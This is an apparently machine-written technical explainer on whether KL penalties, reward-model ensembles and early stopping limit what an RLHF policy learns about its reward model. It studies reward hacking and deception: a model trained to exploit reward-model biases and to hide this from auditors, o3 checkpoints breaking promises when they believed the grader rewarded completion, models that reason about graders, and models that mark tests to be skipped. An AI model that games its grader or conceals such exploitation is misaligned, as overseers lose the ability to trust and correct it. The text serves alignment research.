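# Do KL penalties, reward-model ensembles and early stopping limit what a policy can learn about its reward model?

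## What does it mean for a policy to probe a reward model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements about which answers are better. People compare pairs of answers, a separate network called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains on the reward model's scores. The language model in training is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, which here are responses to a prompt. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places RLHF within a longer sequence of training stages, where it mostly shapes style and preferences that people find hard to quantify.

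During training, the reward model scores very many of the policy's responses. Each score carries a little information about the reward model, and through it about the people whose choices it imitates. A policy probes the reward model when it obtains this information by collecting scores, whether or not anything in the policy aims to do so. Developers already limit how far a policy can optimise against its reward model, because past some point the answers get worse. No experiment seems to have directly measured whether those limits also keep the policy from exploring the reward model or retaining information from the scores. The evidence therefore has to come from related work on overoptimisation, privacy and reconstructing rewards from behaviour.

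### From comparisons to scores

A reward model usually starts out as a language model itself. Developers attach a small linear layer that turns the network's last internal state into one number, r(x, y), the score of response y to prompt x. The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a mark on the one that a person preferred. What connects the marks to the scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a judge prefers response y₁ to response y₂:

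$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the two scores are 2 and 1, the predicted probability is σ(1), about 0.73. Training adjusts the network to minimise −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), averaged over the pairs. For this pair, the loss is 0.31 if the person preferred the response with the higher score and 1.31 if they preferred the other.

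Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so adding a constant C(x) to every score for one prompt changes nothing: (r₁ + C) − (r₂ + C) = r₁ − r₂. Scores of 102 and 101 fit the human data exactly as well as 2 and 1. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that the constant can vary from prompt to prompt. If several reward models have different constants for the same prompt, the median or minimum of their scores is meaningless. To address this, the paper adds a small term to the loss that pulls the two scores of each pair towards a sum of zero.

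A policy can learn almost nothing about what people like from a single score. The reward model captures human judgements in the differences between its scores for the same prompt, so the policy needs scores for at least two responses to that prompt to learn about those judgements.

### The training loop and the KL divergence

A dataset supplies a prompt, the policy samples a response, the reward model gives the whole response a single score, and a learning algorithm updates the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. The updated policy then responds to the next prompt. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that established this approach in 2022, used 33,000 prompts to train its reward model and 31,000 for this final stage of training. In the standard loop, the score affects the policy only through these parameter updates and is never part of the text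 the policy receives as input.

Best-of-n sampling uses a reward model without further training. The policy draws n responses, and the system keeps the one with the highest score.

Developers who do train the policy want to know how far it has moved from the reference policy, the fixed model from which training started. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

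Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. After training, the policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37 nats (0.53 bits). An unchanged policy would have a divergence of zero, and one that always answered A would have a divergence of ln 2, about 0.69 nats. If the reference policy had given A a probability of only 0.01, moving to the same 0.9 would have produced a divergence of 3.8 nats, because the divergence is most sensitive to increases in the probability of responses that were unlikely under the reference policy.

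A KL penalty reduces the reward by β times the divergence, where β is a coefficient the developer picks. At β = 0.1, the move from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces the reward by 0.037 points. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 include such a penalty.

### Overoptimisation and the defences against it

The reason for a KL penalty is that the reward model only approximates human judgement. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied this without collecting large numbers of human labels, by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the humans. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and its labels were used to train and test smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A policy then optimised against one of the small models, whose output is the proxy score, while the large model supplied the gold score,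 which counts as the truth in the experiment. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose for a while and then fell. Training past that turning point is overoptimisation, an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy earns higher scores from the reward model even on new prompts, but those scores no longer reflect what people wanted. Familiar examples include long, confident answers that help nobody and strings of rare tokens that raise the score because of some quirk in how the reward model learned.

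Independent, normally distributed error would not by itself make the gold score fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Picking responses for a high proxy score then raises the gold score by half a point, on average, for each extra point of proxy score. Gao and colleagues prove the general version of this result and conclude that the decline they saw requires noise with a different distribution or another mechanism. Eisenstein and colleagues describe a plausible mechanism. The reward model learned from a fixed set of human preferences, and as the policy changes, it produces responses less like the ones in that set, which the reward model is more likely to misjudge.

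So an overoptimised policy has, in a sense, found where its reward model is wrong. But a policy can also find those errors without being overoptimised. It can stop well short of the turning point even after the reward model has scored an enormous number of its responses, so a good gold score is no evidence of how much of the reward model those responses explored.

Developers have several defences, all meant to protect the gold score. The KL penalty lowers the reward as the policy moves away from the reference policy. An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, in the hope that they err on different responses. An uncertainty penalty lowers the reward for responses whose scores seem unreliable, judged by disagreement within an ensemble or by some other estimate. Early stopping ends the run before the gold score turns down. A hard constraint sets a limit that the policy may not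 cross. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) formulates the whole problem this way, with a policy that maximises its proxy score subject to a KL budget K, and calls some such budget the consensus recipe. Refreshing means collecting new human preferences on the current policy's responses and retraining the reward model on them.

### Three things that "learning about the reward model" can mean

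Coverage is the set of responses that the reward model scores during training, and how often it scores each. A developer could determine it from the training logs without looking at the finished policy.

Recoverability is how well someone could reconstruct the reward model's scores from the trained policy. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, start from the result that every language model defines an implicit reward model, which suggests that a policy might also hold a record of the reward model's scores. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, tuned small language models on known feedback, which in one task rewarded words that people had rated as positive. They then gave the tuned models sentences that differed only in how favourable a word was and recorded how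 far the internal activations shifted. They trained a simple regression model to estimate the feedback from the activations, and compared its estimates with the true feedback to measure what the language model had absorbed. The language models were tiny by present standards and the sentiment reward was a word list rather than a trained network, but the method works without a log of which responses were scored in training.

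In the remaining sense, representation, a policy probes a reward model if it contains facts about the reward model or the people behind it and acts on them. A policy can score highly without doing this. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it and does not automatically create thoughts about reward. If a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the robot's routines for finding and carrying rubbish get stronger, but its network need not represent the button. Turner makes this argument for the family of algorithms commonly used in RLHF, but adds that starting from a pretrained language model changes the initial computations in ways the essay does not analyse.

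That gap matters because a pretrained model may have read a lot about how developers train models like it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether such beliefs affect behaviour in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the automated grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership valued honesty; in the other, these preferences were reversed. Both copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

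So some models act on what they believe about their grader, and in this run the tendency grew with training. But the grader in those documents was an automated code checker, so it would be a stretch to apply the same numbers to a reward model trained on human preferences.

A defence can limit one of these without limiting the others, as the two-response example shows. If β is high enough to keep the policy at its reference, the policy still answers A half the time and B half the time, and the reward model still scores both. Coverage is complete at a KL divergence of zero, but recoverability is nil because the policy is identical to the reference. If a lower β lets the policy move to 0.9 and 0.1, coverage barely changes, but anyone who compares the policy with its reference can tell that A scored higher. The policy doesn't need to represent a scorer in either case. In the o3 experiment, by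 contrast, invented documents gave a model beliefs about its grader without the grader scoring anything. A KL penalty during RLHF would do nothing about beliefs that were in the model before RLHF began.

Real prompts have far more possible responses than any run could sample, so β affects which ones the policy samples, though the size of that effect has to be measured.

### Why anyone would want a policy to stay ignorant

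The reason to worry about a policy learning its reward model thoroughly comes from an older proposal in AI safety, and it is not obvious to a developer who cares only about good answers. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) call for more work on advanced systems that do not model humans. Their example of a human model is a machine-learning model that accurately predicts people's yes-or-no approval of described outcomes. A reward model is very nearly the same thing, except that it outputs a number instead of a yes or no. Lambert writes that reward models compress complex features of the preference data into a form that later training can use, so a reward model is also a rather concentrated human model.

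Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is that a system is harder to audit if it models what people approve of. Suppose a system designs a city's transit network, and people inspect the plan before building it. If the system knows about transit and nothing about people, a plan that looks good is decent evidence of a good plan. If it also has a model of what people approve of, the plan may look good because it suits the inspectors. The more information the system's output shares with the inspectors' judgement, the less evidence the inspection provides. Kumar and Garrabrant accept that people who keep debugging a system until its output pleases them also create some pressure towards pleasing output, but they think it is much weaker than pressure inside the system's own optimisation. On this reading, RLHF applies the stronger kind, since every update pushes towards predicted approval.

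They also worry about bugs. If a programming error flips the sign of the objective, it is better for that objective to be about puzzles than about human preferences. They also think a system that models people accurately is only a small design change away from one that manipulates them.

Kumar and Garrabrant grant that the proposal has an obvious drawback, since most of the information about useful behaviour comes from human preferences. Oversight also works against the proposal, because people who inspect and correct a system's reasoning teach it something about themselves. Even abstract puzzles contain some information about their designers, but Kumar and Garrabrant expect training on human text and video to produce human models far more readily than training in a generated virtual world would.

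A language model is trained on a vast amount of human writing before the reward model scores anything, so no KL penalty or ensemble can keep it from knowing about people in general. A defence could still keep it from learning what this particular group of raters approves of and where the reward model gets their preferences wrong. If the same raters or the same reward model later help to audit the policy, the audit would depend most on the policy not having this information.

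## How much can the scores tell a policy, and do they tell it about its trainers?

A reward model with L distinguishable score levels can produce Lⁿ different sequences of n scores, so n scores carry at most

$$\log_2 L^n = n\log_2 L \ \text{bits.}$$

If a reward model uses 256 levels and scores a million responses during a training run, each score carries at most 8 bits and the whole run at most 8 million bits, whatever the learning algorithm.

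A limit on the number of queries needn't protect the raters' judgements, because the scores can carry more information than the raters' labels. If the raters compared 100,000 pairs and left one binary label on each, the labels hold at most 100,000 bits. The scores can carry up to 8 million bits, 80 times as much. That is only 0.05% of the 16 billion bits in a reward model with one billion 16-bit parameters, but most of what those parameters hold is knowledge of language that the policy has too. The part that came from the raters is much smaller.

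Both figures are upper bounds. A label carries a full bit only if both outcomes were equally likely beforehand. When the Bradley-Terry model gives one response a 73% chance of winning, the label carries 0.84 bits on average. The choice of 256 levels is also somewhat arbitrary. A network that outputs a 32-bit number could nominally pass on 32 bits per response, but the last digits mostly reflect arbitrary details of the network's weights and would be far more useful for copying the network than for learning about the raters. A developer could lower the bound by rounding the scores. The policy's KL divergence from its reference separately limits how much any one of its responses can reveal.

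### How much of that reaches the policy

Training uses only a fraction of this capacity. The scores reach the policy only through parameter updates, which take roughly this form:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_i A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Here θ are the policy's parameters and the yᵢ are its sampled responses to prompt x. The gradient term is the direction to change the parameters to make yᵢ more probable. The algorithm computes the advantage Aᵢ from the scores, and it determines how far the parameters move and whether they move in that direction or the opposite one. The policy can learn from a response's score only through these advantages.

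Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular algorithm, computes advantages by sampling several responses to the same prompt, subtracting their average score and usually dividing by the scores' standard deviation. With two responses scored 2 and 1, subtraction gives +0.5 and −0.5. This loses nothing about the raters, because their comparisons fixed only the difference between the scores. Division then gives +1 and −1 however large or small that difference was, so its size is lost. Two scores on 256 levels can carry 16 bits, but after division the update keeps only which response scored higher, which is one bit if there are no ties.

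If the million responses came in 500,000 such pairs, the ceiling for the run would drop from 8 million bits to 500,000, which is still five times what the labels can hold.

The total is even lower because similar responses tend to get similar scores, and a result that someone could have guessed from earlier results carries little information. If the winner of each pair were 90% predictable, each comparison would provide 0.47 bits and the whole run would provide about 235,000 bits. The winner would have to be about 97% predictable for the total to fall to 100,000 bits.

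Training also has to separate the features of an answer that earned its score from those that didn't. An answer may be 500 tokens (word fragments) long, and the same advantage multiplies the gradient for every token. If an answer scored well because of its bulleted list, the update also makes its needless apology and its factual mistake more probable. These coincidences average out only over many responses, some with the list and no apology and others with the apology and no list. Separating the features uses up much of the information in the scores, and there is no formula for how much is left.

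### Does it matter that the bits are few?

Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares reinforcement learning with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, each token can supply at most about 16 bits of information. Ord estimates about 3 bits for most of pretraining, when the model can already guess much of what comes next. In reinforcement learning on pass-or-fail tasks, the model may write 10,000 tokens, or a million on the longest tasks, to receive at most one bit. Ord concludes that the shift to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

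RLHF is less extreme because the answers are shorter and the scores are finer-grained. An 8-bit score for a 500-token answer comes to 0.016 bits per token, about 190 times less than Ord's 3.

The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't easily explain how well reinforcement learning works. Reinforcement learning can take a language model from barely managing a task to doing it almost perfectly in a few hundred or a few thousand updates, sometimes with clear gains after ten. Fine-tuning a model on its own successful answers supplies a signal for every token, so it should work better if only the number of bits mattered, yet it tends to work less well. A plausible explanation is that the two kinds of training supply bits about different things. A reward is entirely about the task, while predicting web pages teaches a model about spelling, geography and how people behave on forums, very little of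 which bears on any one task.

Ord accepts part of this. He grants that success or failure is nearly always relevant to a task, while a lot of text on the internet has very limited value, and he warns that an upper limit on the available information doesn't measure how much is learned. His best guess is that reinforcement learning gives great depth in narrow areas and little breadth. The remaining disagreement is about how much the count of bits matters. Ord expects a gap this large to have important practical effects. The other view is that a few relevant bits are enough whenever the pretrained model is already close to the desired behaviour.

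The second view is probably the better guide to what a policy can learn about its reward model, though it is less comforting. Every bit in a score is about the reward model. A few bits can also tell a learner a lot if it already has the candidate answers, since ten bits are enough to single out one of 1,024 equally likely descriptions of a group of raters. A model that has read a lot about people, and about how developers train models, may start with many such descriptions. Nobody seems to have tested whether RLHF selects among them in this way.

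There is evidence that a learner can identify a reward model's biases from its scores if it starts with hypotheses. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model propose possible biases in plain words and refine them over repeated rounds. The method recovered known biases and found new ones. Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open-weight reward model, often favoured responses with redundant spacing or made-up content. But this procedure was designed to find biases. An ordinary policy has no such procedure, and may learn to add redundant spacing without ever forming the explicit belief that the reward model favours it.

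### Habit and knowledge

Information about a reward model can be recovered from a policy that doesn't represent the reward model. For example, a policy that has learned to use redundant spacing carries such information even if it has no concept of a reward model.

In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider an agent in a world with n states and m possible actions in each. They show that an observer who starts out knowing nothing about how the world responds to actions gains exactly n log₂ m bits about the world by learning which policy is optimal there. This holds for any reward that varies between states. With three states and two actions, there are 2³ = 8 possible policies. Each is optimal in an equal share of the possible worlds, so learning which one is optimal gives the observer 3 bits. The proof makes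 no assumption about how the agent works inside, so the result holds for a lookup table as well as for a planner that simulates the world.

The theorem concerns how a world responds to actions, but a similar calculation works for a simplified reward model. Suppose there are 1,000 prompts with 16 possible responses each, and that for each prompt, independently, any of the 16 is equally likely to score highest. A policy that always gives the top-scoring response then carries 1,000 × log₂ 16 = 4,000 bits about the reward model. It could hold all of this information by learning the best response to each prompt separately.

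If the raters stop liking bulleted lists, a policy with a list habit keeps writing lists until training removes the habit, whereas a policy that represents the raters' tastes could adjust as soon as it learned of the change. It could also use that representation on a new kind of prompt or in front of an auditor. Turner's argument that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it gives some reason to expect habits. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of their o3 experiment, gives an example from coding. A model can learn to mark difficult tests so that the test software skips them, and collect the reward every time, without reasoning about how anyone grades its work. They add that the reverse also happens, when a model reasons about what its grader rewards and still behaves well.

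### A model that learned about reward models by reading

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers built a model that exploits flaws in reward models and hides that it does so, then asked four teams to audit it. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the original team trained the model and repeats most of the procedure with Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta.

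The model got this knowledge from synthetic documents, which the researchers used to continue its pretraining. The documents described 52 invented biases of reward models and attributed them to an invented Oxford study. They claimed that reward models favour recipes that contain chocolate, even where chocolate is completely inappropriate, and Python code whose variable names break the language's usual convention. They also claimed that reward models give lower scores to health advice that sends people to a doctor. At this stage the model only learned to predict the text, and its answers were not scored.

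Each team then trained its model to act on what it had read. The original team trained it to imitate example responses and then used reinforcement learning. In their replication, Sheshadri and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of responses and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. They sampled six responses to each prompt, four of them with an instruction to maximise the reward model's score. No reward model with these biases existed, so they used a language model to count how many of the biases each response exploited, then paired the two responses with the highest counts with the two with the lowest. Both teams held five biases out of this training. Sheshadri and colleagues removed every example in which their classifier found that one of the five applied or could have applied.

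After DPO, the model exploited both the practised and the held-out biases more often than before. The comparison covered ten biases, with 100 prompts for each. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the model only on the high-scoring responses, it exploited the practised biases more but the held-out ones less than it had after training on the documents alone. They tentatively suggest that the filter missed some examples in which a held-out bias could have applied but the response ignored it. Imitating those responses would teach the model to ignore the bias. DPO would be less likely to teach this, because it learns only from the contrast within each pair, and the low-scoring response usually ignored the bias too.

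The biases are arbitrary, so a model could hardly deduce one from another. A preference for chocolate in recipes gives no clue to which variable names are preferred in Python. The model must therefore have learned of the held-out biases almost entirely from the documents, and training on pairs seems to have added a general disposition to exploit whatever biases it knew of. The replication did not test this inference directly, which would have required a run without the documents.

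The model's activations support the same conclusion. Sheshadri and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activations into components that people can try to interpret. One component was active both on the documents that described the biases and at the tokens where the model exploited one, such as when it added needless decimal places or recommended a film. The match is imperfect, because in the original Llama model the same component responds to chemistry and to technical writing in general. Still, if the model had only learned 46 separate habits, there would be no obvious reason for one component to be active on both the descriptions and the behavior.

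Asking a model what it knows about its reward model is not a reliable test. When questioned before the final stage of training, this model would explain that its odd way of writing probabilities came from a reward-model bias. After the researchers trained it to conceal this, it almost never confessed, even when the questioner already knew the secret. Comparing a fine-tuned model with the original model can work better. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) ran fine-tuned models and their base models on ordinary text and listed the tokens whose next-token scores fine-tuning had raised most often. In models with injected biases, the lists pointed to more than a third of the biases without any targeted questions.

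Scores therefore seem to be a slow way to teach a policy about its trainers. A policy would need a great many scored responses to absorb as a habit what a few documents can state outright. But the scores may still affect whether the policy acts on what it learned from the documents.

### Models that reason about their graders

The audit model was entirely artificial. Laboratories have also looked for knowledge of graders in the models they train for real use, where nobody deliberately put it there.

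*Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), published by OpenAI, covers part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. It defines "metagaming" as reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight that lie outside the scenario the task describes. Metagaming became more common over training, in both capability and alignment tests. On the alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model remarked that this might be an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training contained no alignment tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the trend, since metagaming also rose steadily in a task where the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant.

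A model's beliefs about its grader can be false. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that a model may realise that a task tests its alignment and then wrongly conclude that the grader rewards following dangerous instructions. In one task, o3 considered a widening range of hypotheses about what earned reward, which sounds more like guesswork than progress towards the facts about its grader.

Guesses can still steer behaviour, as the o3 experiment with broken promises showed. Højmark and colleagues also ran a milder version about coding style, in which the documents described a conflict between the grader's preference and that of the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU regulation. As reinforcement learning progressed, the model increasingly followed the grader's preference. When the conflict was between two of the other authorities, it favoured neither by much. So training had made the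 model more responsive to beliefs about graders in particular, rather than more obedient to authority in general.

RLHF relies on a model to judge each answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has evidence from a setting closer to this, because language models judged the policy's behaviour in some of its coding environments. Anthropic's researchers took 50 random tokens from each episode and used a natural language autoencoder, which translates a network's activations into English, to look for signs that the policy was aware of a grader. This awareness grew over training, mainly in the environments where Anthropic saw a high risk that the policy would exploit a language-model grader. The policy rarely mentioned the grader in its visible text. Usually it seemed only to expect a grade, but in some cases it appeared to choose its actions to satisfy the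 grader.

The researchers then suppressed the pattern of activity associated with this awareness. The model became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, advertise its own good conduct or announce that it was following instructions. Its reward for behaviour also fell. This is probably the best evidence so far that training on a model's judgements can lead a policy to represent its grader and earn more reward by doing so. But suppression changed how the model presented its work much more than the work itself, and the experiments used a version of the model that differs in important ways from the released one.

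Awareness of graders doesn't always grow during reinforcement learning. Three months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reported how often the model mentioned a grader when the prompt had not. It did so in most of the longer agentic coding episodes from the start of reinforcement learning, and the rate hardly rose afterwards. In environments for alignment and for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the rate was about 5% at the end of training. The two system cards don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. But much of the later model's awareness must have arisen before reinforcement learning.

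A policy can also learn to expect a grader without learning much about the people behind it. None of these studies tested whether a policy had learned from its scores who its raters were or what they cared about.

### What a policy can learn without any scores

Pretraining is the obvious source of knowledge about trainers. The audit model learned 52 biases from text alone. A KL penalty may even help preserve this knowledge, since it discourages the policy from moving away from a reference model that already has it.

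A prompt can also reveal what the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, in a prompt that included stray metadata about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4. Sheshadri and colleagues ran a similar test in which they showed models news articles, one of which revealed a preference of reward models, and then asked about an unrelated article. They measured how much more the models followed a preference when it belonged to a reward model than when it belonged to someone like an academic reviewer. This difference grew by 11 percentage points over training in the original audit's model, a version of Claude Haiku, but only slightly in the Llama version. In both tests, the model could learn the preference from a single prompt, before anything had scored a response to it.

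The choice of tasks is harder to hide. Anthropic found little awareness of graders when Mythos 5 did real coding work inside the company, so something about the training tasks must have triggered it. Rewriting some of the training prompts to look more like real use made the self-advertising habits rarer but reduced the awareness only modestly. Tasks can also reveal what developers want. Thousands of questions from worried patients, for example, are evidence of the developers' priorities even before the reward model scores any answers.

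The standard defences act on the reward, the reward model or how far training moves the policy. They don't change the pretraining text, the content of prompts or the choice of training tasks. To keep a policy from learning about its trainers, developers would have to filter the pretraining text, remove descriptions of grading from prompts and make training tasks hard to distinguish from ordinary use.

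## Does a KL penalty limit which responses get scored?

With a KL penalty, training maximises the policy's average score minus β times its KL divergence from the reference policy. For a single prompt, the objective is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

This has an exact solution. Multiply each reference probability by e^{r(y)/β}, then divide by the constant Z that makes the results add up to one:

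$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z, which also means that anyone who had the optimal policy, the reference policy and β could work back to the scores, up to a constant. Substituting this for r(y) in the objective leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

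The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the optimum.

### A ceiling on rare responses

Suppose the scores for a prompt lie between 0 and R. Then e^{r(y)/β} is at most e^{R/β}, and Z is at least 1, so

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\le e^{R/\beta}.$$

No response or set of responses becomes more than e^{R/β} times as probable as it was under the reference policy. The bound is more useful for sets, such as all medical advice written as limericks, because any particular 500-token answer is extremely improbable.

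Take a kind of answer that the reference policy produces once in a billion samples, and suppose that it scores R while everything else scores 0. The optimal policy then produces it this often:

| R/β | Largest possible increase | Expected number in a million samples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 148 times | 0.15 |
| 10 | 22,000 times | 22 |
| 15 | 3.3 million times | 3,300 |
| 20 | 485 million times | 327,000 |

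The reward model will probably never score such an answer at R/β = 5, but at R/β = 20 nearly a third of the answers it scores are of this kind. A ratio of 20 isn't unusual, since a score range of two points with β = 0.1 produces it.

The table shows the most favourable case for the rare answer. If ordinary answers already score R/2, then at R/β = 20 the rare answer appears about 22 times in a million samples instead of 327,000, because Z is much larger. A response's frequency therefore depends on how far it outscores the ones the policy would otherwise give.

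So a strong penalty limits coverage, at least for the policy that maximizes the penalized objective. This limit doesn't apply to the intermediate policies produced during training.

### Why a low KL divergence leaves room for rare probes

KL divergence is an average over the policy's samples, and a rare event adds little to an average. If a policy gives a share α of its samples to a kind of answer with reference probability q, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, its KL divergence is very nearly

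$$\alpha\log\frac{\alpha}{q}+(1-\alpha)\log(1-\alpha).$$

For α = 1% and q = one in a billion, this comes to 0.161 − 0.010, or about 0.15 nats, and the reward model would score the rare kind of answer 10,000 times in a million samples. If the policy instead divided the same 1% evenly among 10,000 kinds of answer, each with a reference probability of one in a billion, the divergence would be only 0.06 nats, and the reward model would score each kind about once.

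Gradual drift can produce over 30 times as much KL divergence as the 1% probe. If training slightly changes the tone of every answer, at 0.01 nats per token, a 500-token answer accumulates 5 nats. A developer who monitors average KL divergence will notice the drift but could easily miss the probes.

At R/β = 5, probes add little to the average penalty, but the optimal policy almost never makes one because the penalty falls entirely on the samples that contain the probe. On those samples the policy's probability is ten million times the reference probability, so the penalty is β × ln(10⁷), or about 16β. At R/β = 5 this is 3.2R, more than any score could offset. Averaged over all samples, the probes add about 0.03R to the penalty and at most 0.01R to the score. A policy that only maximises penalised reward should therefore avoid them, but one that gained something else from probing would give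 up only a few per cent of the score range. At R/β = 20 the penalty per probe falls to 0.8R, which a high enough score can exceed.

Other measures of divergence penalise rare probes much more heavily. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that a KL penalty is too weak to prevent overoptimisation. They add a penalty on the χ² divergence, which averages the probability ratio, whereas KL divergence averages its logarithm. By their definition, the 1% probe has a χ² divergence of about 50,000, compared with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. The ceiling on the probability ratio falls from e^{R/β} to roughly 1 + R/β, or from 485 million to about 21 when R/β = 20. They designed this penalty to protect answer quality, but judging from its formula, it would also keep rare responses away from the reward model.

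The χ² divergence also determines how far one can trust the reward model on the policy's responses. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) bounds the reward model's average error on those responses by its error on its own training data times √(1 + χ²), where χ² is defined as twice the quantity above. If the training data came from the reference policy, the 1% probe makes this factor about 316. So a policy can stay within a fraction of a nat of its reference while the bound on the reward model's error becomes hundreds of times looser.

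### What would lead a policy to make such probes?

In ordinary training, the policy samples from its own distribution, so if a kind of answer has a probability of one in a billion, a million samples will almost certainly not include it. Training can't reinforce an answer that the reward model never scores. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, call this passive exploration and regard it as a defect, because the policy may hardly ever give the best answers.

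Their remedy is a bonus for unusual responses, which would produce the kind of probe in question. Earlier researchers had proposed similar bonuses, but Li and colleagues prove that, with a standard KL penalty, training with a common version leads to the same policies as training without it. With several other divergences, that version favours responses the reference policy already gives often. Li and colleagues' own bonus corrects for the reference probability. In their experiments, it moved sampling towards responses that were improbable under the reference policy and generally gave better results than passive exploration. Every run kept a penalty on divergence from the reference policy, whether KL or another kind, so a policy trained with such a penalty has not necessarily kept to familiar responses.

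A policy might also deliberately probe the reward model to find out which responses it scores highly. This would be difficult in the standard loop, because the policy never sees its scores. A model that reasons about its own training could conceivably do it, but the experiments on awareness of graders didn't report it.

A third route requires no bonus or plan, because some strange behaviour is much more probable under the reference policy than it looks. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. Mixtral, an open-weight language model, was both the student and the reference policy. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5 out of 1. The policy learned to say nothing, and the student also said nothing for the rest of the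 transcript.

Cohen and colleagues limited the policy to a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. The 20-nat policy used much of its budget on the first few silent turns. Further silence added almost no KL, because a language model that sees several empty turns in a row predicts another one. The 10-nat policy did this less consistently. When GPT-3.5 compared the transcripts, it chose the untrained model's over the 20-nat policy's 89% of the time and over the 10-nat policy's 85% of the time.

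The general argument is that a model trained to imitate people can't rule out simple patterns that people would never follow, and reinforcement learning can amplify whatever probability the model gives them. Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised predictor. After an event unlike any in the predictor's data, some policy earns almost the maximum reward with a KL divergence from the predictor that depends on how simple the event and the reward are to describe. This holds however safely the people it imitates behaved. Mixtral is far from that ideal, but the silent teacher experiment shows that the mechanism is real. People therefore can't judge whether the penalty will prevent a behaviour by how bizarre it seems to them.

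They had wanted to use an ordinary KL penalty with a fixed coefficient, β, but couldn't make it work. Either the policy found a high-reward strategy and the penalty became too small to matter, or β was so high that the policy never learned anything.

### What happened when researchers varied the penalty

The classic measurements come from the gold-model experiments of Gao and colleagues, with policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. They described the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence. The curves that fitted were

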